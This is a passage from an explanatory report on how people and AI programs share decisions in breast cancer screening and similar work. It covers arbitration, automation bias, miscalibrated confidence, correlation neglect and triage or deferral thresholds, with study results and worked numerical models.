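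Whether this is a good trade depends on which cancers are counted. With the program as second reader, arbitration spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall and dismissed 117 cancers, or 33 women spared for each cancer. Fan and colleagues weighted one missed cancer as equal to 162 false alarms, and by that standard the arbitration did far more harm than good. But the original screening had found only 24 of the 117 cancers. Counting only those, arbitration spared about 160 women for each cancer, so the harm and benefit were roughly equal. The true ratio is somewhere between the two, because a recall would have revealed some, but not all, of the 93 cancers found later.

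Getting arbiters to trust the program more won't fix this on its own, because they would also uphold more of its false alarms. They need information that separates its correct flags from its false ones. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, having the program take earlier mammograms into account, and giving readers feedback on how its past flags turned out. They also raise the possibility of recalling women with very high scores without arbitration. Both uses of the scores require good calibration. If the program overstated its confidence, the displayed values would mislead arbiters, and some healthy women would be recalled with no arbiter to overrule the program.

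### Does it matter who raised the flag?

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial ran from 2021 to 2022 with nearly 55,000 women. Two radiologists and an AI program read each mammogram, and a consensus discussion settled the flagged cases. The trial's first results, in 2023, showed that one radiologist and the program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis, led by Karin Dembrower, of how the consensus discussions treated flags from different readers. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

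| Who flagged the woman | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The program | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The program and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as one flagged by only the program. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in the program's group. They were also more likely to recall a woman flagged by both radiologists but not the program than one flagged by one radiologist and the program, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled from the second group. When two radiologists agree and the program doesn't, they are often making the same false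 alarm. Agreement between a radiologist and the program was much better evidence of cancer, as one would expect if their errors are less correlated.

This suggests that the panel held the program to a stricter standard, but doesn't prove it. The program's flags may include a few obvious cancers and many clear false alarms, in which case a fair panel would recall few of the women but find cancer in many of those it recalled. Dembrower and colleagues proposed that the cause could be mistrust of the program, or that the program responds to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the dismissed women turned out to have cancer, and that follow-up was still to come.

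German data show a similar imbalance. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a program issued an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the program classified it as suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 cases that the program had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 cancer diagnoses. So about 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.25% of the cases they sent to conference despite a normal tag.

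A service with figures like these could reasonably arbitrate the two kinds of disagreement differently, perhaps by spending most of its arbitration time on the program's flags and requiring a stronger reason to recall a woman the program has cleared. But the figures depend on the threshold. A program set to flag more women would add weaker flags, and its figures would soon be less impressive.

### What Aberdeen tested live and what it simulated

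Patients' treatment depended on the arbiters in the Aberdeen study, called GEMINI, but not in the London study. De Vries and colleagues ran only one of GEMINI's 17 workflows entirely live, the additional review of flagged women whom routine reading had cleared. They simulated six others from the program's stored output. The remaining ten combined an additional review, live or simulated, with a simulated change to the second reading.

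Two or three senior readers carried out each additional review. They found 11 cancers from 55 recalls, or one for every five recalls, about the same rate as in the centre's routine screening. A human reader had originally flagged four of the 11 women but an arbiter had cleared them, so the program's flag gave their cases another review.

Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, while an ordinary reading takes about a minute. The reviewers recalled 0.8% of the women in these shortest reviews and 31% in the few that lasted more than two minutes. The longer look need not have caused the recalls, since people also look longer at a worrying image. Their reason for rejecting a flag was that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram in just over half of cases, and that it looked benign in another 30%. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers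 can override a program efficiently. It could also mean that the reviewers dismissed some cancers too fast. The three-year follow-up needed to find out was not yet available.

According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, one of the 11 women understood that her tumour was too small for the human eye to detect. The first readers had cleared her, but the clinic recalled her only because senior readers looked at the area the program had flagged and agreed with the finding.

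| Workflow | How tested | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional review of the program's flags | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| The same, at the strictest threshold | Simulated | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Program replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both clear the woman | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Program replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first, at the strictest threshold | Simulated | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
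| Main workflow: the first and third rows combined | Part live, part simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The headline result, more cancers found with less work, comes from the main workflow. The extra cancers were actually found, but the saving in work was estimated by a simulation that assumes everyone reads exactly as before. The simulation also assumes that one person does each additional review. The saving falls to 25% with two people and 19% with three.

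The number of recalls stays level in the main workflow because one set of recalls replaces another. Under the simulated change, the second reader no longer sees women whom both the first reader and the program have cleared, which removes about 59 recalls, none of which had led to a cancer diagnosis. The additional review adds 55 recalls, which led to 11 cancer diagnoses. On this evidence, recalling women because the program flagged them found more cancers than recalling women whom only the second reader suspected of having cancer. The evidence comes from one program in one region, though, and an IT fault kept the images of almost 5,000 women out of the study.

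*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, published in 2023, reported that a similar additional review in Hungary had led to 24 more cancers being found and 70 more recalls over three phases. In the two pilots, the program flagged about 11% of women for review. The site then chose a stricter threshold for live use, at which the program flagged 7.4%, because its arbiters could not have handled more. Their workload determined the threshold, regardless of how the harm of a miss compared with that of a false alarm.

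### The pooled comparison

Sossavi and colleagues pooled their 13 studies by the program's role. The figures compare each arrangement with the reading it replaced, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means no change.

| Role of the program | Studies | Cancers found | Recalls | Change in arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | −21% to +305% |
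| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | −28% to about 0, where reported |
| Shows its marks to the radiologist | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | About 0, where reported |
| All | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) | – |

The only clear difference is that triage reduced recalls. The threshold in each triage study was set to preserve the existing service's sensitivity, so the studies' close agreement on cancers found is less impressive than it looks.

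The number of arbitrations varies widely, largely because thresholds differ. In one Australian simulation, replacing a reader with a program raised arbitrations by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at a stricter one. Our two-curve model shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If the errors are independent, the radiologist and the program disagree about 970 of the 10,000 cases at the intended threshold. They disagree about 1,640 if the threshold is half a standard deviation too lenient, and 680 if it is too strict by the same amount. If a service adds no arbiters to deal with a lenient program, its existing arbiters may start to hurry.

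Most of the pooled studies are also simulations, and some are biased against the program. When the first reader and the program disagreed, Sharma, Marinovich and their colleagues used the original arbiter's decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the original second reader's. If only the program flagged a cancer, both original readers had cleared the woman and nobody had arbitrated, so the simulation cleared her too and the program got no credit for the detection. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work by Marinovich's group, which found that such reconstructions underestimate the effect on both cancer detection and recalls. A pooled figure of 0.98 may therefore be a poor guide to how many extra cancers a program could find with live arbiters.

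The British EDITH trial should provide better evidence, since its arbiters will have the program's output when they make real decisions. It has begun recruiting but has no results yet, and cancers that appear between screenings will take up to three years to emerge. The University of Glasgow jointly leads the trial's Scottish part with the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, according to its announcement *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). De Vries notes there that the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme, having earlier found the evidence insufficient in quantity and quality.

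### Essays marked by a person and checked by a program

Examination boards use a form of arbitration too. On the writing section of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, one person has marked each essay and a program has checked the mark. If the program's mark is close to the person's, the person's mark stands. If the two are too far apart, a second person marks the essay, and the candidate receives the average of the two human marks.

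In this arrangement, the program's mark only determines which essays get a second human reading and never counts toward the result. A faulty program therefore cannot directly give an essay a wrong mark, but it can leave a human's wrong mark uncorrected. For example, a long, fluent essay with no substance may get a high mark from both the person and the program, and because the marks agree, nobody reads it again.

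A miscalibrated program makes this check catch errors mostly in one direction. Suppose the board calls in a second person whenever the marks differ by two points or more, and the program marks every essay one point too low. If the first person marks an essay one point too high, the gap is two points and the essay gets a second reading, but if that person marks it one point too low, the two marks agree and the candidate keeps the low mark. The board would see a reasonable number of second readings, but nearly all would be of essays the first person had marked too high, and candidates marked too low would have to appeal.

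## What happens when the person sees the machine's opinion before deciding?

In advisory reading, the radiologist sees the program's marks or score and then decides alone. Arbiters also see a program's flags, but only for the cases sent to them. An advised radiologist gets the program's opinion on every woman, which is usually that there is nothing to mark. The clinic's errors are therefore the radiologist's, and the program affects them only by influencing the radiologist's decisions.

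### A weighted average of two miss rates

Strigini and colleagues' second model, which they called sequential, covers this arrangement. Its only inputs are how often the radiologist misses a cancer that the program has marked correctly and how often they miss one that it has not. It makes no assumption about how advice affects people.

Let m be the share of cancers that the program misses. Let r be the radiologist's miss rate when the program is right, and w the rate when it is wrong. Then

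radiologist's miss rate = (1 − m) × r + m × w = r + m × (w − r)

Strigini and colleagues called the difference w − r the coherence index. It is 0 when the radiologist does equally well whether the program is right or wrong, and 1 when the radiologist finds a cancer exactly when the program does. Under the formula, better software can't reduce the share of cancers the radiologist misses below r, even if the program finds every cancer.

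In a worked example with invented but realistic numbers, 90% of the cancers in ordinary screening are easy and 10% are difficult.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Program's miss rate | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Radiologist's miss rate when the program is right | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Radiologist's miss rate when the program is wrong | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Coherence index | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Radiologist's overall miss rate | 0.143 | 0.605 |

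The radiologist's miss rate over all cancers is 0.189. Suppose the developers can cut the program's misses tenfold, but only for one kind of cancer. Doing so for the difficult cancers lowers the radiologist's miss rate to 0.171. Doing so for the easy cancers lowers it only to 0.187, even though they account for about 6 of the 10 misses that the program makes per 100 cancers. Radiologists find most easy cancers with or without the program's mark, so correcting the program there changes little. With a perfect program, the rate would still be 0.166.

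The clinic would also have underestimated the miss rate if it had relied on averages. The program misses 10.4% of all cancers and the average coherence index is 0.086, which gives a predicted miss rate of 0.175. The true rate is higher because the program fails most often on the cancers where the radiologist depends on it most. The rate also varies with the mix of cases, and would be 0.235 for the same radiologist and program in a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult.

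The coherence index can be high even when the program has no influence on the radiologist. In our earlier example of parallel reading with a correlation of 0.5, the radiologist never saw the program's output, yet missed 8 of the 80 cancers that the program found (10%) and 12 of the 20 that it missed (60%). That gives an index of 0.5, entirely because the same cancers tended to be hard for both. To measure influence, researchers need to compare people who see the advice with people who read the same cases without it.

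### How advice makes errors coincide

Now suppose that the two readers' errors are independent when they read separately, so the radiologist misses 20% of cancers whether or not the program marks them, and both miss 4 of the 100. The clinic then shows the program's output to the radiologist, who misses 10% of the cancers it marks and 50% of those it doesn't. With the program at its intended threshold, the radiologist now misses 18 cancers instead of 20, but the number that both readers miss rises from 4 to 10. The advice alone has created a correlation of about 0.42 between their errors. This could also explain the October finding that raters who had seen a model's answers did worse on the questions it got wrong.

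The program's threshold now affects the radiologist's own decisions. Suppose the radiologist wrongly flags 4% of the healthy women the program doesn't flag and 20% of those it does. If these rates stay the same when the threshold changes, the thresholds from our two-curve model give the following results.

| | Half a standard deviation too strict | As intended | Half a standard deviation too lenient | Radiologist without advice |
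|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's misses | 37 | 20 | 9 | – |
| Advised radiologist's misses | 25 | 18 | 14 | 20 |
| Program's false alarms | 158 | 495 | 1,249 | – |
| Advised radiologist's false alarms | 421 | 475 | 596 | 495 |

A program that is too strict makes the radiologist miss more cancers than they would have missed alone. This can't happen under the either-flags rule with separate reading. The break-even point here is a program that misses 25% of cancers, which happens when its threshold is only about a sixth of a standard deviation too strict. The harm occurs even though the radiologist still looks at every image and can overrule the program.

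This can happen even to a careful radiologist. At the intended threshold, about 1 in 470 of the women the program does not flag has cancer, compared with 1 in 100 of all women, so radiologists are right to suspect cancer less in the unflagged women. At the strict threshold, about 1 in 260 unflagged women has cancer. A radiologist who is used to the intended threshold will therefore be too easily reassured after the change to the strict one.

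People may eventually adjust, which would change r and w. But Strigini and colleagues pointed out that cancers are rare and a program's misses rarer still, so readers may see too few misses to notice that the miss rate has changed.

### Film readers and missing prompts

The first evidence of this problem in mammography is more than twenty years old and concerns software called R2 ImageChecker. It marked an average of about two areas per case for the reader to examine and did not offer a diagnosis. In a British trial, 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without its prompts, and the prompts had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity.

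That trial contained few cancers that the software had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had made no marks on 9 of those 20 and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the prompts. Their low sensitivity surprised the researchers, who then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts.

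| Cancers | Number | Found by readers with prompts | Found by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The coherence index shows how much of this the prompts caused. Readers with prompts did 42 percentage points better on the correctly marked cancers than on the other 20, but readers without prompts also did 33 points better on them. Most of the gap therefore arose because the software failed on cancers that were also hard for people. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, and leaving them out narrows the overall difference to 61% against 73%.

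The remaining effect is also less certain than it looks, because readers were not randomly assigned to see the prompts. Readers with prompts found 9 percentage points fewer of the correctly marked cancers and wrongly recalled fewer healthy women (10%, against 14%), although neither difference was statistically significant. They may have been less willing to recall women to begin with, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap was much larger, at 25 points, for the unmarked cancers.

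Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations. A reader who sees no marks may search the film less carefully, or may notice something suspicious but decide that it must be harmless because the software didn't mark it. Both are errors of omission, in which automation bias leads a person to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. A recent eye-tracking experiment gives some support to the first explanation. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

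Separating the roles of person and machine is harder than it sounds if readers reinterpret what they have seen. The software's developers tried to do this by designing it only to help readers detect features, and in the trial it printed its marks on separate paper copies. But the readers seem to have used the absence of marks as a diagnosis. In the original trial this even helped with some healthy women, because readers who were unsure about them moved closer to the right answer when they saw the prompts.

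The readers also didn't reliably notice that the software had become much worse. It had missed about a third of the cancers in the earlier sets and now missed two-thirds. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about the differences, but five of them thought the prompts had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

### Which readers lose from advice?

An average effect of zero can hide a benefit for some readers and a loss for others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial's data. They sorted the cancers by how many readers had missed them without prompts, and ranked the readers by their sensitivity plus specificity without prompts.

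For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software's prompts raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the 6 most discriminating readers, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked about four in five of the easier cancers but only about one in four of the difficult ones. The best readers apparently lost some of their advantage on the cancers that the software missed more often.

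This analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing where the prompts seemed to help or harm, and one group had only six people. Regression to the mean may also have affected the result, since readers picked for unusually good performance without prompts will tend to do less well the next time, whether or not they see prompts. The researchers thought this had little influence, because a reader's rank was only weakly related to sensitivity. The finding is best treated as a reason to report results separately for strong and weak readers.

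More recent experiments suggest the opposite about experience. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and told the radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI system, though no such system existed. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

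| Experience of reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Because the researchers invented the errors, a weakness shared by people and software can't explain them, unlike in 2004. But the differences combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A system that is wrong in 30% of cases after a perfect start is also unusual.

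*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include a comparison without AI. Nine readers each judged 20 cases, scans of the brain's arteries, with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings. Experience seems to protect readers from false alarms to some extent, but it was far from enough in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The 2013 finding doesn't directly contradict this, because it concerned skill rather than years of practice, and hard cancers left unmarked rather than wrong suggestions.

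### Would showing the machine's confidence help?

Dratsch suggested several remedies, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Software could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach users how the system produces its outputs, and users could be made to feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these proposals.

A displayed probability should help a radiologist who can't otherwise tell a borderline mark from a very strong one. But if the program is miscalibrated, the display makes its error more persuasive. In our earlier example, the program showed a 99% chance of cancer when the real chance was 50%, which would give the radiologist a bad reason to ignore their own doubts.

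*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gives some evidence that this happens. In a simulation, trainee doctors in breast imaging received risk estimates, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the trainees' accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category, but led them to choose worse treatment plans. When trainees chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the plan to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that measured only how accurately trainees categorized the images would have found little effect from the wrong estimates.

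### A second reader after a program or a colleague

Advice from an AI program may be no more dangerous than advice from a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI program read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. A second radiologist then saw the boxes, could accept, dismiss or add to them, and made the final decision. The researchers chose at random whether the boxes came from the program or a radiologist, and whether the second radiologist knew which.

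| First reader | First reader alone: sensitivity | First reader alone: specificity | After the second reader: sensitivity | After the second reader: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| The program | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The researchers had set the program's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and it came close. At that threshold, the program raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did. The second readers removed many of them, but not enough for specificity to match that of two radiologists. A poor threshold therefore affected the final decision even though a person had reviewed every box.

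Across all 1,760 double readings, second readers missed 4% of the cancers that the first reader had found and 62% of those that the first reader had missed, which gives a coherence index of about 0.57. The index again combines influence with shared difficulty, and the two cannot be separated because no group of second readers worked without boxes.

When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the program had read first as when a radiologist had (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). They interpret this as healthy scepticism, mostly about the program's false alarms. The program's mistakes may instead have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its boxes around large, harmless calcium deposits, which a radiologist would seldom flag, but only 21% of those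 around harmless masses.

Disclosure was randomized, so it gives cleaner evidence. Second readers corrected an error by the program in 19.1% of readings when they knew the boxes came from a program and in 13.6% when they did not. Telling readers the source is easy, which makes it an attractive remedy if the result holds up with more than four second readers.

Second readers also erred through scepticism, dismissing 13 cancers that the program had correctly marked but none that a radiologist had marked. Disclosure doesn't seem to have made this worse, since 7 of the dismissals happened with disclosure and 6 without. The consensus panels in ScreenTrustCAD also recalled fewer of the women flagged only by the program. Radiologists call this distrust algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement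 by five radiology societies, warns of both.

The results may not carry over to ordinary screening. Of the 220 women, 85 (39%) had cancer, which probably made the readers more alert. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

### Child-welfare workers who overruled wrong scores

The best-known evidence against automation bias comes from a software error at a child-welfare hotline. Call workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated, and software gave them a risk score for each report. The highest scores required an investigation unless someone approved an exception. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its information about families' previous contact with the service, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) later worked out what the scores should have been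 and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers often departed from the scores. They sent about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation, and only 66% of those marked for mandatory investigation. These figures show independence but not good judgement, since workers could have overruled right and wrong scores equally often. More importantly, they overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. When the software had understated the risk, workers were more likely to investigate than the displayed score suggested. When it had overstated the risk, they corrected for the error much less, and only in the highest band. Perhaps they considered a needless investigation a smaller mistake than failing to investigate when a child was at risk.

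The study compared the decisions with corrected scores, not with what happened to the children, so it can't show that each override was right. But it does show that people can catch a machine's errors in ordinary work without knowing anything has gone wrong.

One likely reason is that the workers had other evidence. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct family history in the same data systems, according to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). They were also free to act on what they found. The scores were miscalculated for reasons unrelated to how hard a case was for people. A radiologist who disagrees with a program usually has only the image the program has already analysed, perhaps with earlier mammograms. These workers were therefore unusually well placed to correct the software, and a clinic shouldn't expect the same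 from its radiologists.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A program's agreement with a radiologist confirms less when both used the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two flags based on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. If the AI only repeats what the doctor has already seen, the chance stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

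Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into the value of whatever the AI knows that the person doesn't, and a penalty for combining the AI's opinion badly with the person's own. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. One way to combine opinions badly is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. A person who combined the two opinions perfectly could never lose by seeing the AI's, because they could always give it no weight.

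Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from the same group, turned this into a formula for yes-or-no decisions. Each side's evidence consists of many small cues. Let H and A measure how informative the person's and the AI's cues are, let λ be the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and let b be the weight that the person gives to the AI. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a person who ignores the overlap completely is right with probability

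Φ( (H + bA) / √(2 × (H + b²A + 2bλA)) )

Without the AI, the probability is Φ(√(H/2)). The last term under the longer square root, 2bλA, is the penalty for double counting, because any random error in the shared cues enters the decision twice.

Suppose H is 1, so that the person alone is right 76.0% of the time. Suppose also that they already have 90% of the AI's cues and give the AI's evidence full weight (b = 1). The formula then gives the following results.

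| AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|
| 56% | 75.7% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.0% |
| 77% | 76.8% |

An AI that is right 65% of the time does more harm than one that is right 56% of the time, because the better AI gives the person more evidence to count twice. Once the AI is right about 74% of the time, its new cues make up for the double counting. From about 77%, the AI does better alone than the person does with its help, so combining the two is the best choice only when the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%.

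The losses in the table are less than one percentage point, so the paradox should not be overstated. They grow if the person also overtrusts the AI. Someone who gave the 65% AI twice its proper weight would be right 73.4% of the time, while someone who gave it half would be right 75.8% of the time. Distrust can therefore partly offset double counting. Overlap makes a larger difference. If only 30% of the cues were shared, the same AI at full weight would raise the person's accuracy to 77.5%. In general, harm is possible only if λ, the share of cues in common, is greater than 1 − b/2, which is one half for someone with full trust.

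Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the cues used by AI and by people depends mainly on the subject matter and stays roughly constant as AI improves. This follows if a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool. If they are right, a more capable program's evidence will be no newer to the radiologist than a weaker program's. Kong and colleagues found that two AI models answering the same kinds of question overlapped with people to different degrees, which is some evidence against a strict version of this claim.

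### Does it help to judge first?

Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker recorded an answer and a confidence level, saw the response of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. Both models are now well behind the best. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

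The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, but they gave its answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while the model alone would have scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and the model alone 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

This is a poor test of correlation neglect because the workers and the models shared little evidence. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the level at which double counting does harm. They could rule out complete neglect, but could not tell how far people allowed for the overlap. A radiologist and a program looking at the same mammogram probably share much more evidence.

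In the experiment, workers who answered first switched to GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time when it differed from theirs. A rule that picked the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on each question, would have switched about 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Having committed to an answer may have made people reluctant to give it up. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the model's reasoning and notice when it made no sense. Every worker in this analysis answered first, so the analysis can't show whether people who saw the AI's answer first would have trusted it more or been right more often.

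Telling readers to judge first is weaker than using a system that makes them do so. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the prompts, but nothing stopped them from looking at the prompts early or from revising a sound judgement afterwards. Strigini and colleagues thought that reading the films first would better protect the radiologist from bias, but they had foreseen that people might slip into using both sources together because it was faster.

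If the software withholds its output until the radiologist has recorded a decision, the clinic knows what the radiologist thought alone and can count how often the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one, or a wrong one into a right one. To stop the advice from overturning correct decisions to recall patients with cancer, the clinic also has to restrict what the advice can change. In the additional review in Aberdeen, the program's flags could reopen a case that people had cleared, but the absence of a flag could not cancel a recall. Under such a rule, a program that flags too few cases cannot lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they have already found. The clinic gives up the time savings that made the program attractive, because people still have to read every mammogram without help before they can use its advice.

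## What happens when the machine chooses which cases a person sees?

A clinic can save reading time by using the program's score to choose which mammograms radiologists spend less time on. Under rule-out triage, no radiologist reads the low-scoring cases. Deferral also lets the program decide the highest-scoring ones. A more cautious design sends low-scoring cases to one radiologist and high-scoring cases to two.

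These designs differ in how much harm a wrongly low score can do. Suppose the program mistakenly gives a cancer in our example a low score. In a clinic with one radiologist, rule-out triage cuts the chance of finding that cancer from 80% to zero. Now suppose a clinic has two radiologists, either of whom can recall the woman, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Removing one of them cuts the chance only from 88% to 80%. Deferral does the same harm here as rule-out triage.

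### The rule for deferring

In 1970, Chow studied programs that could decline to answer, and how their accuracy changed as they declined more often. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* traces the field from there to programs that take account of who receives the declined cases. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) frames the choice as a comparison of costs. Each side's cost is its error plus a penalty, which for a person could be the time spent reading. The program should decide a case if

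program's expected cost < person's expected cost

Suppose a woman has a probability p of cancer. As in some earlier examples, let a miss be as bad as 100 false alarms and a reading cost a fiftieth of a false alarm. The radiologist misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. The expected costs, in false alarms, are

program clears her: 100p

program recalls her: 1 − p

radiologist reads the case: 20p + 0.05(1 − p) + 0.02

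Clearing her is best if p is below about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100, and recalling her is best if it is above 4.4%. In between, the radiologist should decide.

In our two-curve model, the program then clears 5,976 of the 10,000 women, recalls 387 and passes 3,637 to the radiologist. If the two readers' errors are independent, the clinic misses 6 cancers and raises 493 false alarms. A radiologist working alone would miss 20 cancers and raise 495 false alarms, and would have to read almost three times as many cases. Deferral does this well only because the program's probabilities are correct and the radiologist is as accurate on the deferred cases as on any others.

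### Why a low average error rate can mislead

A simpler rule counts all mistakes equally. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the program passes a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program is. This rule minimises the number of mistakes, but it can be very poor for finding cancers.

If a woman has a 3% chance of cancer, three times the average, the program would be right 97% of the time by clearing her, while the radiologist would be right about 95% of the time, so the program clears her. It clears everyone with a risk below 5.9%, which is 97% of all cases. Only 0.3% of those decisions are wrong, but they miss 30 of the 100 cancers.

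A similar problem appears in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 13,896 examinations. The researchers deliberately included many cancers (1,254). Closing every case with a score of 1 to 5 out of 10 would have removed 54% of the examinations and 39% of the false positives. Only 1.2% of the closed cases were cancers.

| | Number in the sample | Closed by the program | Share closed |
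|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 949 | 15 | 1.6% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 305 | 74 | 24.3% |
| All cancers | 1,254 | 89 | 7.1% |

The program's error rate on the cases it closes also depends on how common cancer is. If 1% of the women had cancer, with the same mix of types, the error rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.12%, but the program would still close 7% of the cancer cases.

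Not all 89 cancers would be missed because of triage. The original radiologists had also cleared the 74 women whose cancers appeared between screenings, and some of those tumours may not have been visible. Compared with existing practice, the clearest loss is the 15 cancers that screening had found. A clinic considering triage should ask for these counts separately, because they can't be worked out from an error rate of either 1.2% or 0.12%.

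### What overconfidence does

Suppose an agency lets software decide 6,000 cases by itself because its stated error rate is 1%. The agency expects 60 errors, but if the true rate is 5%, there are 300, and nobody is assigned to look for the 240 it didn't expect. If people had read the same cases and corrected four in five of the software's errors, only 60 would remain.

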